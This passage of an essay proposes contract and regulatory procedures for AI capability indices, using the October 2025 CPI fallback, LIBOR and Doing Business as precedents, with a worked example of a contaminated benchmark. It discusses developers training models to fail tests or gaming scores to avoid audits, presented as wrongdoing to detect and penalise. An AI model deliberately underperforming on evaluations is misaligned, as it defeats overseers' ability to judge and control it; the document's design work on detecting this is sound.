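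Closing Doing Business was defensible because the doubts concerned its administrator, the World Bank. But the Millennium Challenge Corporation, an American aid agency, had used parts of the index to help decide which countries qualified for grants, and it had to find other measures. The World Bank did not publish the first results of its new index, Business Ready, until October 2024, so a contract tied only to Doing Business would have had no current score to use for years.

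### A value that never came

American inflation-linked bonds, whose interest and principal rise with the consumer price index, already had a fallback when the index for October 2025 was not published. The Bureau of Labor Statistics could not collect that month's prices during the government shutdown of October and November. It decided against collecting them later because its surveys do not rely on people's memory of past prices, and it never published an overall index for the month.

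Under the Code of Federal Regulations (2014), if the index for a month is not out by the end of the following month, the Treasury calculates a substitute:

substitute = last index × (last index / index 12 months earlier)^(1/12)

The index was 324.800 in September 2025 and 315.301 a year earlier, a rise of about 3.01%. The twelfth root turns this into a monthly rise of about 0.25%, so the October figure is

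324.800 × (324.800 / 315.301)^(1/12) = 325.604

The U.S. Treasury announced this number on 26 November in *Treasury Uses Index Contingency Provisions for Treasury Inflation-Protected Securities* (2025) and added that it would keep the number even if the Bureau later published an actual figure. According to Mondo Visione, privately traded inflation swaps generally use the Treasury's method too, with another formula as a backup.

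The Bureau filled the gap in October prices differently for its own calculations, reusing September's prices for most goods and April's for rents. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *2025 federal government shutdown impact on the Consumer Price Index* acknowledges that this can understate inflation when prices are rising. The Bureau followed its existing rules because a new method devised at the last minute "could have been perceived as manipulating the data unscientifically". Its November index was 324.122, lower than the Treasury's figure for October. Unadjusted prices often dip in November, but the old rents also held the index down, and that effect lasted until April 2026.

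Tipswatch's *Synthetic calculation results in 0.25% inflation for October* (2025) predicted that the missing October index would matter less as new data arrived. That is right for anyone who keeps an inflation-linked bond for years, since its value follows the latest index. The gap matters more for a bond that matures a few months after it. These bonds follow the index with a lag of about three months, so the payment on a bond that matured on 15 January 2026 depended slightly more on October's index than on November's. If the substitute was 0.2% too high, the holder got about $1.10 too much per $1,000, which is a small error to accept in return for a number that neither side could dispute.

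The Treasury's rules are weaker when the price index changes permanently. The Treasury must replace the index if the government discontinues it, or if the Secretary judges that it has been fundamentally altered in a way that seriously harms investors. The second condition lets the Treasury drop a flawed index that still exists, which the Barnardo's pension scheme could not do. But the Treasury owes the payments, and its Secretary's decision is final. In an AI contract, neither the developer nor the bank should have that power.

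The formula works because prices change slowly and people expect them to keep rising. An AI contract could do the same when a duty depends on the best model on the market, adding expected growth to the last value as it would for a delayed index. But a formula can't supply the score of a new model that nobody has tested.

### A procedure for an AI index

**Reporting suspected gaming.** Anyone, including rivals, customers and the developer's own staff, should be able to report suspected gaming to someone outside the company. The warnings at Barclays went no further than its compliance department. Rivals might file baseless complaints, so a report should include evidence that can be checked, such as a leaked question or two conflicting scores. The administrator would have five working days to decide whether to investigate, and would have to give reasons for refusing. It should also investigate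 without a complaint if a model does much better on public questions than on hidden ones.

If a developer is suspected of gaming the index, the administrator can investigate, because it has the records and understands the tests. If the administrator is suspected, as with the World Bank's Doing Business index, someone else has to investigate. The contract should name an outside evaluator that neither party has paid in the past two years, give it access to the model and the test logs, and set a deadline of perhaps 30 days for the investigation.

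While suspected gaming is being investigated, a duty that already applies should continue, though the developer can postpone steps that are expensive to reverse. If a developer is suspected of lowering its score to avoid a duty, that duty is not yet in force, so the contract should impose a light provisional one, such as limits on access to the model.

**Restating values.** Past LIBOR values were not corrected, and people who had lost money had to sue for damages, whereas the World Bank published corrected ranks. The administrator of an AI index should also publish corrected values and keep the originals available with a note. The corrected values should apply to all future duties, but should reopen past duties only within the window for ordinary corrections. This time limit should not apply to a party that gamed the index itself, because it would reward developers who hid their gaming well.

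**Fallbacks.** The contract should list them in order:

1. the same index without the affected tests
2. a new test with hidden questions
3. a second index, with a threshold that the parties converted in advance
4. a decision by a named expert

The expert comes last because a person can always give an answer, even when the data are poor.

**Penalties.** A developer that avoids a $2 million audit by gaming the index, and has a 25% chance of getting caught, still profits on average unless the penalty is more than $6 million in addition to the cost of the audit. A contract usually can't impose a penalty that large, because English courts refuse to enforce a payment out of all proportion to the other side's legitimate interest, and American courts apply a similar rule. The contract can make the developer pay for the investigation and let the bank cancel the licence, but large fines have to come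 from a law. A discount for developers that confess, like the one Barclays got for settling, would also reveal more cases.

Penalties for individuals depend on clear rules. Out-Law reported that Wheatley wanted a new crime of making false statements to manipulate LIBOR. Prosecutors had to rely on older laws for earlier conduct, with mixed results. In 2022 an American appeals court overturned the convictions of two former Deutsche Bank traders because prosecutors had failed to prove that the bank couldn't have borrowed at the rates it submitted. In 2025 the UK Supreme Court quashed two traders' convictions because the judges had misdirected the juries. A rule that developers must submit a model "in good faith" would invite similar disputes. A developer could instead certify that it has used its best known settings and hasn't trained the model to fail. If a model underperforms without anyone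 having instructed it to, the developer should still owe the duty but should not be fined.

**Appeals.** Either party should have 14 days to appeal to a panel that includes a statistician, an evaluator and a lawyer, none of whom took part in the investigation. The panel would have another 30 days to decide. A fine can wait for the decision because the developer can pay later, but a safety duty should continue during the appeal, or developers would appeal just to delay it. The panel's decisions on technical questions should be final, and a court would intervene only if someone broke the rules or exceeded their powers.

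### A contaminated index, step by step

On 1 March the administrator publishes a value of 163 for the developer's model, above the bank's threshold of 160. The developer has 60 days to begin the $2 million audit. On 11 March an engineer at another company discovers that answers to two of the index's ten tests have been on a public website since the previous autumn, and reports this to the administrator, including the site's address.

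The administrator confirms the leak within five working days, announces that the value is under investigation and hires the outside evaluator. The developer hires an auditor and spends $250,000 on preparation. It can postpone the rest of the audit until the evaluator reports.

On 17 April the evaluator reports that the model got 91% on the leaked questions and 74% on new ones of the same difficulty. The other eight tests show no such gap. Without the two leaked tests, the model's value is 158.6. Models that never saw the answers score 1 point lower on average without those tests, so the evaluator also has to lower the threshold by 1 point, to 159.

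The model is now 0.4 points below the threshold. With only eight tests, the standard error is 2.5 points, so there is about a 44% chance that the model is really above the threshold. The parties expected close results and had agreed that a restated value ends an existing duty only if it is at least 2 points below the threshold. The audit duty therefore continues, and the evaluator moves to the next fallback, a full test in which new hidden questions replace the leaked ones. On 8 May the evaluator reports a value of 156.5, and the duty ends.

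The bank appeals, arguing that the new questions are harder than the old ones. The panel tests five older models, which never saw the leaked answers, on both versions of the index. They average 0.3 points lower on the new one, so the panel raises the value by 0.3 to 156.8 and rejects the appeal. If the models had averaged 4 points lower, the adjusted value would have been 160.5 and the audit would have gone ahead.

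Someone still has to cover the $250,000. If the developer trained on the leaked answers without the usual checks for test questions, it should pay, because its carelessness produced the high score. If the administrator leaked the answers and the developer took reasonable care, the administrator should pay through its insurance or the levy that funds it. The administrator also has to retest every other model that might have been trained on the answers, since other contracts may depend on those models' scores.

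If the evaluator had instead found that the developer trained the model to fail, and that a published value of 156 should have been 164, the audit would be due immediately. The developer would also pay for the investigation, and a regulator could fine it.

### Should the duty stay in force by default?

The main reason to keep the duty, as when an index expires, is that developers shouldn't profit from ruining the index. Suppose a developer owes a $2 million audit every year for five years. If the duty ended when the index was ruined, the developer could save up to $10 million by anonymously posting the test answers online. Keeping the duty also protects the bank, which did nothing wrong and may have agreed to use the model only because of the audits. Borrowers with LIBOR loans still owed interest after the scandal, and hardly anyone thought they should stop paying.

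But LIBOR borrowers had agreed to pay interest whatever the rate was, whereas the developer agreed to an audit only if its model was above 160, and nobody may know whether it is. If one of twelve developers games an index, this default could leave the other eleven with duties based on figures that no one trusts. The bank would also have little reason to help repair the index, because it would keep getting audits at the developer's expense. The objection is more serious when the duty is set by law, because a legislature that imposed a duty above 160 never authorised it for models whose capability is unknown.

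An unnecessary audit does much less harm than an unnecessary ban on release. Audits should therefore continue by default until a fallback measure produces a result, while a ban should lapse after perhaps 90 days unless new evidence supports it. The developer should be able to end either one sooner by passing a new test. The bank should pay part of the cost of any audit after the first, so that it has a reason to want the index repaired. If the bank or the administrator inflated the score, the audit or ban should end at once.

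Continuing existing duties does not cover models released while the index is unusable. A temporary threshold based on an input, such as training compute, could cover them. For example, the audit duty could apply to any new model trained with at least as much compute as the smallest training run that had already produced a model scoring above 160. This threshold would miss a model that reached the same ability with less compute, so it should expire as soon as the administrator can publish reliable scores again.
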